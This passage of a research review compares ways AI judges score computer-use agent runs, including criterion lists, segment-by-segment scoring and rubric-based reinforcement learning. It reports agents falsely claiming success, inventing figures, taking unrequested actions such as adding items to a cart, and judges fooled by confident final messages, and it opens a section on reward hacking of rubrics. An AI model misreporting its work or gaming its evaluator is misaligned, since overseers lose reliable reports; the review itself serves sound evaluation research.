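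The researchers also selected 284 hard runs, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on. The best judge's accuracy fell to 69.7% on these runs. About 70% of them had failed, so a judge that rejected every run would have been about as accurate.

Across all the judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and in two thirds of all errors the judge accepted unfinished work. A majority vote of three top judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, because the judges tended to get the same runs wrong. On about 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote can't identify which one.

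AgentHorizon, the October 2026 benchmark by Lù and colleagues, tests a narrower skill. People recorded 166 hours of desktop work on Windows, macOS and Linux. Of the 1,373 items, 523 pair a recording with the instruction it fulfils, and 850 pair a recording with a closely related instruction it doesn't fulfil. The run with a pentagon in place of a triangle is one of the mismatched items.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, for 528 hard items. An item counted as hard if three open models, judging it eight times each, got at least six of the 24 verdicts wrong. Judges with tools could open screenshots and search the action log, while those without tools received the whole recording in one request.

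| Judge model | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 64.6% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 52.1% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 49.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 46.8% | 60.1% |

Four of the eight models did better with tools and four did worse. GPT-5.5 gained the most. It opened an average of about 12 screenshots per run, so it evidently benefited from choosing what to look at. But the tools weren't the only difference between the two conditions. Without tools, each screenshot was shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels, which may have hidden details from GPT-5.5, and some open models saw four frames merged into one image. Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. With the same prompt, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in one agent program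 and 51.2% in another.

### What judges rely on

Sun and colleagues looked for the source of the leniency by removing parts of the input. Varying the number of screenshots hardly affected accuracy. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. They conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, which would explain why a failed run that ends with a confident claim so often passes.

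AgentHorizon's results seem to suggest the opposite. When Lù and colleagues removed the screenshots and left the instruction and action log, balanced accuracy was only 57.7%. But people made those recordings, so they contain no agent's explanations of its actions, and even a judge that favors such explanations would have to rely on the screenshots.

If that is right, separate criteria might help by making the judge look for specific evidence before it accepts the agent's account. Training the judge is another possible remedy. Sun and colleagues trained a small open model on nearly 100,000 judged runs. It still gave one overall verdict, but the share of hard failures it caught rose from 14.1% to 57.6%. However, the share of hard successes it accepted fell from 97.7% to 66.3%.

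Human labels need checking as well. In AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark of 1,302 runs by web agents, no AI judge reached 70% precision, meaning that human annotators had labelled more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted as failures. Rosset and colleagues later had an expert recheck 30 runs that the annotators had labelled successful. The expert found that 8 of them had failed under the annotators' own guidelines. In one, the agent was asked to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose an item with a mobile screenshot.

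### How the Universal Verifier works

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues described in April 2026, is the most fully documented system for judging runs by criteria. It evaluates agents' work on web tasks.

1. Write the list. A model turns the task into criteria with points attached, before it sees the run. Some criteria are conditional. If the user asks what a window seat costs on a direct flight, the price counts only if a direct flight exists.
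2. Find the evidence. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the few best ones per criterion. In a run to find a recommended face wash and buy it on Amazon, one screenshot from the middle scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for buying it. The last one scored 10 for buying it.
3. Score the list twice. The first pass uses only the text of the agent's actions. The second adds the screenshots, which override the agent's claims. Differences between the passes expose invented facts. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, when the page it had read gave 2.8%.
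4. Look for side effects. A separate pass searches for things the agent did that nobody asked for.
5. Judge the outcome. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The second step deals with long runs. In the office example, the truncated folder listing at step 12 should rate as highly relevant to coverage, so the judge would see it no matter how many tidy steps followed.

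The fourth step exists because a list written in advance can't cover everything that might go wrong. For example, one user asked for a comparison of shipping costs for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart. Judges find such failures hard to identify. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 with tools both rejected the run and named the right type of failure for 77.7% of runs that missed their main goal, but for only 24.1% of runs with a harmful side effect. Some of that gap may come from runs that it rejected but mislabelled.

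A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes about 65 model calls to score, most of them to rate the screenshots.

### Invented criteria and cascading penalties

Early versions of the Universal Verifier often failed good runs because the list was bad. Rosset and colleagues describe two main faults.

The first was inventing requirements. One user asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The model that wrote the list of criteria added some for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Under a better list without the three invented criteria, the same run earned 5 of 6 points and passed.

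The second fault was penalizing one mistake several times. Another agent had to list the members of two boy bands and report the net worth of the member with the longest surname. It wrongly picked Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. A naive list of criteria would deduct points for the wrong name and again for the wrong net worth. With the improved version, each action is scored by whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at that step. The agent loses points for miscounting letters, but not for correctly looking up Timberlake's net worth afterward.

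Removing cascading penalties makes the points reflect the agent's work more fairly, but they become a worse guide to whether the user got the right answer. A run that gives the user the wrong person's net worth should fail even if its total is high. A developer who removed these penalties and then accepted every run above a pass mark would accept some of these wrong answers.

### Process and outcome scores

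The Universal Verifier therefore reports the points as a process score and the yes-or-no verdict as a separate outcome score. The two differ mainly when something outside the agent's control blocks it. For example, an agent that finds the right product, is stopped by a login page and reports the problem can earn full marks for process but fail on outcome, because the user still doesn't have the product.

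The difference can be large. When Rosset and colleagues applied the system to runs by GPT-5 on one set of web tasks, 63.5% passed on process and 39.9% on outcome. A developer needs the outcome score to judge whether the agent is useful, but the process score is more helpful for deciding what to fix, since improving the agent won't get it past a login page if it has no password.

Process can be harder to judge consistently than outcome. In Rosset and colleagues' data, pairs of human annotators agreed on outcome with a kappa of 0.57 and on process with 0.45. But in a test on financial tasks, *FinTrace* (2026) found that annotators applied its process criteria consistently, while their agreement on the quality of the final answer was only 0.567. The type of outcome probably explains some of the difference, because the quality of a financial analysis is more a matter of opinion than whether a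 booking exists.

AI judges are also less accurate at rating the quality of the work than at judging whether it succeeded. Sun and colleagues asked them to rate successful runs on alignment (how well the actions matched the user's intent) and efficiency (how few steps the agent wasted). They averaged each judge's accuracy over the rating levels, so always giving the most common rating would score no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 58.7% on alignment, which had two levels (guessing would give 50%), and 68.2% on efficiency, which had three (guessing would give 33%). On alignment, most judges gave the top rating almost regardless of the run. It looks like the successful outcome raised their ratings, though Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment is harder to judge from the record.

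### Comparing judges that use the same model

Rosset and colleagues compared their system with two existing judges that return a single yes or no. WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer and the screenshots, or only the last 30 screenshots if the run is very long. WebJudge picks out the key points of the task, then decides from the most relevant screenshots and the action history. The researchers ran all three with GPT-5.2 so that a stronger model could not explain the difference. The table shows agreement with human labels on whether each run succeeded.

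| Judge | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, 140 runs | | | |
| WebVoyager | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Second dataset, 106 runs | | | |
| WebVoyager | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

On the first dataset, the Universal Verifier accepted fewer failed runs and rejected fewer successful ones than WebJudge and WebVoyager did. It was still strict enough that, at these error rates, an agent that succeeds half the time would appear to succeed about 35% of the time. On the second dataset, it accepted far fewer failed runs than the other two, but it rejected slightly more successful runs than WebJudge and many more than WebVoyager.

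The Universal Verifier led on the first dataset even without GPT-5.2. With GPT-4o, kappa was 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge and 0.53 for the Universal Verifier. With o4-mini, it was 0.44 for WebJudge and 0.59 for the Universal Verifier. But the Universal Verifier's very low false positive rate depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it accepted 36% of failed runs, compared with 45% for WebVoyager's judge.

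These results should be read with caution because the researchers developed the system on the same 140 runs. One researcher spent three weeks and 32 experiments raising its agreement with those labels, so the kappa of 0.64 is probably inflated. Running the system repeatedly with identical instructions also gave values from 0.64 to 0.71, so small improvements are hard to tell from luck.

The three judges also received different evidence. The Universal Verifier received both the full action history and the final answer, while each of the other two lacked one of these. The Universal Verifier also made dozens of calls per run, while WebVoyager's judge made one. A fair test of decomposition would give a holistic judge the same evidence and as many calls.

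Most importantly, the results support the complete procedure over two simpler judges but don't show how much of the gain came from separate scoring, because the researchers changed many things together. They say that good rubric design accounted for roughly half of the gain in kappa, but call this anecdotal because it comes from watching the score rise with successive changes. Elsewhere they credit the way the system selects screenshots. They never removed one component at a time from the finished system. The system also doesn't score criteria independently, since it rescores the whole list together.

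One smaller experiment concerns the last step, turning sub-scores into a verdict. Rosset and colleagues let an AI agent keep improving the finished system. The change they rate as most effective was showing the points total to the model that decides the outcome. If the total was 95% or more, the model had to name a specific critical problem before rejecting the run. This resembles the board's final vote in the Mediating Assessments Protocol. But when the agent reran the system unchanged, kappa was 0.64 again, and the paper's list of experiments describes the earlier result as lucky.

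### Annotators who changed their verdicts

Two outside annotators judged each of the 106 runs in the second dataset after seeing the task, the unscored criteria and the run. They then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. The table above uses these later answers, which the verifier's output may have influenced.

Annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements (16.6%) after seeing the scores. They switched from success to failure in 31 cases and from failure to success in two, matching the system's judgement each time. In the remaining case, the annotator moved away from the system's judgement.

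The paper's finding that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another holds only for the later labels, where its kappa was 0.58, compared with 0.53 between annotators. Against the annotators' first, independent labels, its kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, and it rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful. The paper compares the two simpler judges only with the later labels, so the size of the system's lead without the influence on those labels is unknown.

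The changes may have been corrections. One annotator admitted giving "too much credit for workflows that looked mostly correct" and described cases that anyone can check. One agent found the names of some Brooklyn maps but never gave the user the list. Another, asked to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions, set every filter correctly but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. One would expect such errors from a halo effect, in which a methodical run hides a failure at the end. The system's detailed reasons helped the annotator notice these errors.

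They may also have been anchoring, which means moving towards a judgement they had just seen, whether or not it was right. Of the 34 changes, 33 were towards the system's judgement. Its scores came with detailed reasons, and an annotator who has spent a long time on a run may find it easier to agree than to search the screenshots again. The study had no condition to separate the two explanations, such as showing some annotators a wrong verdict with plausible reasons and counting how many accepted it.

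Probably both happened, in which case the system's real agreement with careful human judgement on these runs is between 0.39 and about 0.6. A team that wants trustworthy labels could keep the two stages but have a third person, who hasn't seen the system's verdict, look at the disputed evidence and settle each change.

### One call per criterion

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between separately scored criteria and one overall verdict on long runs. In its 200 web tasks, an agent works across several sites, for instance to compare insurance policies or plan a trip to all 30 major league baseball stadiums. Each task has 3 to 12 criteria, averaging 6.1. An AI model wrote the criteria along with the task, and one of the researchers checked every criterion.

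The judge checks one criterion per call. Each call contains the task, the criterion, instructions for checking it, the full list of actions and every screenshot. The judge must ignore all other requirements and return success or failure. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

Human annotators labelled 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The criterion-by-criterion verdicts agreed with their labels at a kappa of 0.849, compared with 0.508 for a holistic judge.

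| Judge | Kappa | Precision | Successful runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 0.508 | 84.2% | 69.6% |
| All criteria must hold | 0.849 | 90.1% | 97.0% |

Most of the improvement came from wrongly rejecting fewer good runs. The published figures imply that the false negative rate fell from 30% to 3%, while the false positive rate fell only from about 17% to 13%. This is surprising because a rule requiring every criterion to hold gives the judge more chances to reject a good run. The judge must have made few wrong rejections on individual criteria, or made them on the same runs.

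The test favours the criterion judge, however. The annotators only marked each criterion as met or not, and the researchers counted a run as successful if the annotators had marked every criterion as met. The criterion judge therefore worked from the same list as the annotators, while the holistic judge had to guess what they would count. Some of the holistic judge's errors may be reasonable disagreements about what success required. In a stricter test, a separate group of people would judge whether the user got what they wanted, without seeing the list.

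The judge also can't detect problems that the list of criteria doesn't cover. Each call checks only one criterion, so an agent that met all six but also made an unwanted purchase would pass. Jang and colleagues chose tasks that mostly involve reading and comparing, so this may rarely have happened in their data. For agents that send messages or spend money, the design would need something like the Universal Verifier's search for side effects.

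Still, the result suggests that cheaper models may be usable as judges if they are asked narrow questions. Jang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to judge runs criterion by criterion, and this small model did little better than chance as a holistic judge on AgentHorizon's hard items. The two benchmarks aren't comparable, since Lù and colleagues selected those items for their difficulty and built the failures to look like successes. Nobody seems to have tried criterion-by-criterion scoring on AgentHorizon, though the results would be informative.

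The scoring method can change which agent looks better. The holistic judge put Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.4, with success rates of 25.0% and 21.5%. Scoring by criteria put GPT-5.4 ahead, 33.5% to 31.0%, a gap of only five tasks. The rule for combining criteria into a score matters more. On the 109 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 met 53.2% of the criteria on average but completed only 11.0% of the tasks in full. Partial credit gives useful information about weak agents, but someone who asked for a finished spreadsheet would care more about the rate of full completion.

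Other developers have adopted the method without repeating the comparison. *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents on a simulated user's computer, uses the same judge but weights the criteria, so a run's score is the weighted share it meets. The paper relies on the agreement figures from Odysseys.

### Agreement on single criteria

Several other benchmarks report how often an AI judge and a person agree on individual criteria. On phone tasks, *iOSWorld* (2026) found agreement on 86% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.69. The judge was too lenient in 79 of the 148 disagreements and too strict in 69. These errors were more balanced than those of the holistic judges in Sun and colleagues' tests, which tended to be too lenient, although the tasks and models differ. *iPrefBench* (2026), which covers phone tasks that depend on a user's preferences, found 95.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.89 on 100 runs.

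People may also judge single criteria more consistently than whole runs. In iOSWorld, the judge's kappa with each of four annotators ranged from 0.67 to 0.72 on criteria, but from 0.64 to 0.92 on overall success. The paper takes the narrower range as a sign of this consistency, but the overall figures would vary more by chance alone because each run supplies several criterion judgements and only one overall judgement.

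Two benchmarks borrow from the psychology of rating. *ClawTrack* (2026) tells its AI judge to score each of four qualities independently to prevent a halo effect, and gives human annotators the same instruction. Their scores agreed with a kappa of 0.851 on 50 steps from longer runs. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ties each of three score levels to an action the judge can observe, as anchored scales do in structured interviews. Its judge rates which values an agent's behaviour expresses, not whether the agent succeeded.

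None of these four benchmarks tests its criteria against a holistic verdict. High agreement shows that an AI judge can apply a list much as a person would, but if the list omits something important, both will agree on the wrong answer. In ClawTrack, both could also be subject to the same halo effect, since nobody checked whether the instruction to score independently had any effect.

### Learning the criteria from labelled runs

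A developer might derive the list of criteria from runs whose outcome is already known. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RubricForge, which starts from general judging instructions. A model uses the instructions to judge labelled runs, looks at the cases it got wrong, and rewrites the instructions. After many rounds, the researchers keep the version that does best on a separate set of runs.

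For customer service tasks, the process produced five criteria. The agent should authenticate the user, verify the order, fulfil the request with the user's confirmation, use its tools without errors and communicate clearly. Quinn and colleagues then compared these criteria with the general instructions on 62 new runs, of which 52 had failed and 10 had succeeded. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both agent and judge.

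The learned criteria accepted 6 failed runs, a third fewer than the 9 that the general instructions accepted, though the paper describes this as about half as many. A standard significance test on this three-run difference gives p = 0.248, so a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good. Each method accepted only 2 of the 10 successful runs. Rejecting every run would have been right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the learned criteria. On a second set of shopping tasks, the learned criteria accepted 22 of 47 failed runs and the general instructions accepted 23.

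The comparison also provides little evidence about scoring criteria separately, because the judge reads the whole list and returns one verdict in a single call. The two methods differ in the advice the judge receives about what to look for. That advice can still be useful. In all three runs where the two methods gave different verdicts, the agent had finished with a confident message, and the judge with the learned criteria was not swayed by it.

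Quinn and colleagues argue that a list of named criteria makes each verdict easier to explain, but in one of the three runs the explanation was misleading. An airline booking failed because the payment amount didn't add up, and the agent told the customer it had succeeded. The judge correctly rejected the run, but the main criterion it cited was user authentication, which had nothing to do with the payment. A developer who trusted that explanation would have looked for a fault in the login process.

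## Scoring agent runs segment by segment

Developers also have judges score a run one segment at a time, partly because long records are hard to judge and partly because developers need to locate a fault before they can fix it.

### Long records and faulty steps

Some runs are too long for some models to read. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 logged runs in which agents researched questions or fixed software bugs. The bug-fixing runs averaged more than 600,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and three of the eight models tested couldn't process them. Models also tended to be less accurate at locating errors in longer runs, with a correlation of −0.38 between length and accuracy.

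In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges' accuracy on single steps was 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs, and their accuracy at naming the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. The effect of length was less clear in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small model as judge. On one set of failed runs, the judge's performance showed no steady trend with length, and on another it was poor mainly on the very longest runs.

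Finding the faulty step is a different skill from reaching the right verdict. On the research runs in TRAIL, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall scores had the highest correlation with human scores of any model, at 0.74, but it scored only 0.20 for locating errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.55 for locating errors, but its overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar gap on 29 failed multi-agent runs. GPT-4o named the agent responsible 59.8% of the time and the right step 6.9% of the time, although there were far fewer agents than steps to choose from.

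Knowing which step caused a failure can help an agent do better next time. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system that lists the errors in a failed run, checks which ones the agent later repaired, and picks the one that caused the failure. When agents retried their failed tasks with this diagnosis, average success rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. A diagnosis from one direct prompt raised it nearly as much, to 87.3%. On new tasks, lessons from earlier failures raised success by an average of 5.7 points with the system and 0.3 with the direct prompt, but the 5.7-point gain amounts to only about ten tasks.

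### GUIDE: split, diagnose, summarise

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, describe a judge for agents that operate websites and apps. It works in three stages.

1. Split the run. A model reads the list of actions, without screenshots, divides it into subtasks and describes the aim of each.
2. Diagnose each subtask. A separate call receives one segment with its screenshots, the descriptions of all the subtasks and a screenshot of the final state. It marks the subtask as a success, a partial success or a failure, identifies faulty steps and suggests corrections.
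3. Summarise. A model reads the user's request and the diagnoses, but not the run itself, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

The main test used 932 runs from an e-commerce platform, averaging 19 steps each. Human annotators had labelled 345 as successes and 587 as failures. GUIDE gave the right verdict on 95.8% of runs, compared with 90.5% for WebJudge, which judges selected screenshots together. The published figures imply that GUIDE wrongly passed about 17 failed runs and WebJudge about 60.

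| Steps in the run | GUIDE | WebJudge | Subtasks planned from the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 97.6% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| 10–20 | 94.9% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| 20–30 | 93.8% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| 30–40 | 96.1% | 89.5% | 67.1% |
| 40–50 | 95.9% | 85.3% | 40.0% |
| 50–80 | 93.2% | 75.0% | 27.3% |

GUIDE's lead is largest on the longest runs, but the percentages suggest that this group contained only 44 runs and that the lead there is eight runs. Of the runs in this group, 18.2% had succeeded, so a judge that rejected every run would have been right 81.8% of the time, more often than WebJudge.

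The method in the last column plans the subtasks from the request alone and then matches the agent's steps to them. Its sharp drop in performance suggests that segments should follow what the agent did. But because GUIDE infers each subtask's aim from the agent's actions, it may fit the aims to the run, as can happen with criteria. In the office example, it might describe a segment as "read the 22 contracts" and mark it successful.

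Zhai and colleagues also removed parts of GUIDE one at a time. The error rates below follow from their published precision and recall.

| Version | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain call on the whole run | 85.6% | 13% | 16% |
| GUIDE without splitting | 74.1% | 30% | 19% |
| GUIDE with bare verdicts on segments | 93.2% | 7% | 6% |
| GUIDE with every segment required to succeed | 87.4% | 2% | 31% |
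| Full GUIDE | 95.8% | 3% | 6% |

Most of the improvement over a single call came with splitting and summarising, even when each segment received only a verdict. Applying the detailed diagnostic prompt to a whole run made the results worse. But GUIDE split the average run into about 3.5 segments, so it used five or six calls, and Zhai and colleagues did not compare it with the average of five or six whole-run verdicts.

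GUIDE's gains were smaller on the other tests. On 480 phone runs, its accuracy was 94.9%, compared with 92.6% for WebJudge using the same model. On the web runs in AgentRewardBench, its precision was 86.7%, compared with 82.0% for WebJudge when both used o4-mini. Those web results don't include the share of successful runs accepted, so GUIDE's precision may be higher simply because it was stricter.

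### Judging every logged span

Software for running agents often logs each run as a tree of spans. A span is one unit of activity, such as a call to the model or a tool. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) judge these spans separately and then diagnose the whole run.

The bottom-up part scores each model call from 1 to 5 on qualities such as sound reasoning, and each tool call on whether it achieved its purpose. A span fails if any score falls below its threshold. By default, a failed span also fails every level above it, up to the whole run. The top-down part scores the agent on whether it followed its plan, covered the goal with its tool calls, avoided pointless repeat calls, and gave a complete final answer.

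In one run, an agent had to find airflow figures for two items in a YouTube video, and it made them up. Both the bottom-up and top-down parts detected the made-up figures. Only the bottom-up part detected a badly formed tool call, and only the top-down part detected that the agent had retrieved nothing relevant and kept using a failing approach.

Madvil and colleagues tested the framework on TRAIL, where human annotators had marked 841 errors in 575 of 1,987 spans. They report improvements over the best earlier results of up to 38% in naming error types, 3.5 times in locating errors and 12.5 times in doing both. All three maximums come from the roughly 31 bug-fixing runs.

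| Measure | Research runs: best rival | Research runs: framework | Bug-fixing runs: best rival | Bug-fixing runs: framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the types of error (F1) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.698 |
| Share of flagged errors in the right span | 0.657 | 0.823 | 0.250 | 0.860 |
| Share with the right span and type | 0.239 | 0.616 | 0.051 | 0.638 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed errors. The 12.5-fold gain is a rise from 5.1% to 63.8%, so it partly reflects the best rival's low score. The framework used GPT-5.4 as its judge. When the same model read whole bug-fixing runs in one call, 7.0% of the errors it flagged were in the right span, compared with 86.0% inside the framework.

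These gains are large, but the location measure counts only the spans that a judge flags, so a cautious judge could flag a few obvious errors, miss the rest and still score well. About 29% of all spans contain an error, so random flagging would be right about 29% of the time overall, and a score of 7.0% suggests a problem other than poor judgement. A judge that reads the whole run has to report each span's long identifier, whereas the span being judged is already identified in the framework, so some of the gap may come from misreported identifiers.

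The labels are also uncertain. Madvil and colleagues found that annotators sometimes blamed the tool call and sometimes the model call for the same kind of mistake.

None of these scores measures the overall verdict. Deshpande and colleagues found errors in 144 of the 148 runs, so a perfect span judge combined with the default rule would fail nearly every run. But people had given 44 of the runs with marked errors an overall rating of at least 3.5 out of 5. One run with a perfect overall rating had only left out a formatting tag. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs a better way to turn span errors into an overall score.

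### VitaBench: a window that moves along the run

*VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) tests agents that order food, reserve restaurants and book travel while talking to a simulated user. For each task, people wrote a list of criteria, such as "restaurant within 500m". The judge applies the whole list but reads the conversation in pieces.

1. It starts with every criterion marked as not met.
2. It reads turns 1 to 10, along with the user's full instructions, and updates the marks.
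3. It moves on to turns 9 to 18, keeping the marks from the first window. Each window overlaps the one before by two turns.
4. After the last window, the run passes only if every criterion is marked as met.

The researchers compared four versions of the judge with human labels on runs by the model GLM-4.5.

| Version | Verdicts on tasks that were right | Verdicts on criteria that were right | Kappa | Runs accepted |
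|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and windows | 95% | 88.5% | 0.828 | 20% |
| Criteria, whole run at once | 90% | 87.6% | 0.604 | 19% |
| Windows, no criteria | 22% | – | 0.018 | 91% |
| Whole run at once, no criteria | 32% | – | 0.067 | 82% |

Most of the accuracy came from the criteria. Adding windows to them raised accuracy by five percentage points on whole tasks but by less than one point on individual criteria. With 100 tasks of this kind, the five-point gain is five verdicts if each task supplied one run. Without criteria, the judge accepted most runs, with or without windows. As in the Odysseys test, the comparison may be unfair to the judge without criteria if annotators used the same criteria to label the runs.

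The judge was also right more often about whole tasks than about individual criteria. A run fails if it misses even one criterion, so a judge can correctly fail a run while being wrong about which criterion it missed.

### Faults that no single segment contains

The main objection to splitting by time is that every segment can pass even though the whole run breaks a rule. Suppose an agent may pay supplier invoices of up to $500 each and $2,000 a week in total. It makes five payments of $450 in one week, and a judge scores each payment as a separate segment. Each payment passes because $450 is below both limits, but the total is $2,250, which is over the weekly limit. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a cumulative sum violation and says that a control that checks each action separately, without keeping a total, cannot detect it.

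A later segment can also undo an earlier success. Suppose a user wants a restaurant table for six and a train ticket, and the judge scores the run in VitaBench's windows. The agent books the table, then cancels it in a later window while buying the ticket. The *VitaBench* paper describes a "met" mark as permanent, so the table would still count as booked. Its published prompt, however, allows the judge to reverse a mark if the agent later overturns a correct result, so the booking could be marked as unmet.

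| Turns | What happens | Permanent marks | Reversible marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | The agent reserves the table | Table met | Table met |
| 9–18 | It searches for trains | Table met | Table met |
| 17–26 | It buys the ticket | Both met | Both met |
| 25–34 | It cancels the table to change the seating, then finds the restaurant full | Both met | Only the ticket met |
| Verdict | | Pass | Fail |

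The permanent mark records whether a criterion was met in any window:

final mark = max(mark in window 1, mark in window 2, ..., mark in window n)

This works for a requirement the agent needs to meet only once, such as asking the user about allergies. It fails for a reservation that must still exist at the end, and for prohibitions. In the office example, a judge could mark "sent nothing" as met in the first window, before the agent had written the email.

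Permanent marks for failure would be no better, because agents often repair their mistakes. In 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues found 331 errors that did not decide the outcome, and the agents later repaired 205 of them (61.9%). When GUIDE required every segment to succeed, it rejected 31% of successful runs, and repairs explain much of this harm.

### Carried state, overlap and a final pass

Carrying information from one segment to the next solves both invented examples, but only if the judge carries the right information. A true-or-false mark for "within the weekly limit" stays true after each $450 payment, so the judge needs the running total, which rises from $450 to $2,250 over five payments. In the office example, the judge needs a note that the folder listing was incomplete. A summary containing only "the agent listed the folder" would omit that evidence.

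Splitting up the search for the decisive error in a failed run can make it less accurate if the parts lose their context. Qi and colleagues' system normally receives the current step in full, the previous two in less detail and the rest as brief notes. On two sets of failed runs, it identified the exact step 38.6% of the time on average. When the researchers removed the notes and cut long records short instead, accuracy fell to 17.6%, below the 30.1% that the same model achieved with a single direct prompt. Across a wider group of tests, three earlier systems that divided the search among several calls also did worse on average than one direct prompt to the same model.

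Overlapping windows help less. With ten-turn windows that overlap by two turns, the judge always sees two events together if they are at most two turns apart, but never if they are ten or more turns apart. Overlap keeps a question with its answer, but the judge still won't see a folder listing at step 12 in the same window as a false summary at step 150.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that combines overlapping segments with a view of the whole run, using 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The original error came a median of 48 steps before the end. Reading the whole run at once found the exact step where the error occurred 7.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% for scanning step by step and 3.4% for repeatedly halving the run.

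The researchers' own method summarises overlapping segments, outlines the run from the summaries, and then goes back to the original text of suspicious steps and any earlier instructions behind them. It found the exact step 24.1% of the time with the same model. Removing any one part of the method lowered accuracy, but none of the drops was statistically significant, so it isn't clear which part helps most. Pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step only 40.3% of the time.

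The last reply is a final pass over the whole run. A model that reads everything faces the original problem of length again. One that reads only the diagnoses, as in GUIDE, can find a fault across segments only if the diagnoses mention the necessary facts. For the payments, it would need the five amounts. (The Universal Verifier avoids fixed segments by choosing screenshots from anywhere in the run for each criterion.)

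GUIDE's results show that its final pass recognises repaired mistakes, but not that it catches faults spread across segments. GUIDE accepted about 11 of the 587 failed runs when every segment had to succeed, and about 17 when it used the final pass. Since so few failed runs passed every segment check, faults spread across segments may be rare in 19-step e-commerce runs, or the strict checks may have rejected some runs with such faults for unrelated reasons.

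Tests of error location may also leave out these faults. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) required every error in its set of 1,000 research runs to have boundaries clear enough for annotators to mark the segment where it occurred. Five payments that add up to too much would be hard to mark that way.

A developer may not need a model to connect the segments when checking totals and final states. A program can add up the payments in the log and query the restaurant's system at the end of the run to check whether the reservation still exists.

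## What models learn when trained against separate criteria

The judges described so far scored agents that had not been trained on those scores. Rubric-based reinforcement learning uses the same kind of sub-scores as a reward to train a model. Developers use it for tasks where no program can check the result, such as giving medical advice or writing research reports. In most experiments, researchers train models to write single answers, so they know much more about how models game a rubric in an answer than in a long agent run.

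### From prompt to reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical procedure.

1. The policy receives a question without the rubric and writes 16 answers.
2. A judge reads each answer along with the question's rubric and marks every criterion as met or not met, all in one call.
3. A weighted sum turns the marks into a reward between 0 and 1.
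4. The update compares each answer's reward with the average of the 16, reinforcing above-average answers and discouraging below-average ones.

A criterion with a positive weight describes something the answer should contain, and one with a negative weight describes something it should avoid. Ignoring the minus signs, the formula is

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features avoided) / total weight

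Suppose the question is why anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge marks one answer like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's mark | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Lists three symptoms and explains each | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Advises the reader to see a doctor | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Recommends an iron dose without a blood test | −4 | Not met | 4 |

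The answer earns 11 of 14 points, a reward of 0.79. If the 16 answers average 0.60, the update makes every part of this answer more likely, including any false sentence that no criterion covers. If the judge had wrongly accepted the list of symptoms, the reward would have been 1.00, and training would have reinforced the incomplete list more strongly.

### Training against a weak or a strong judge

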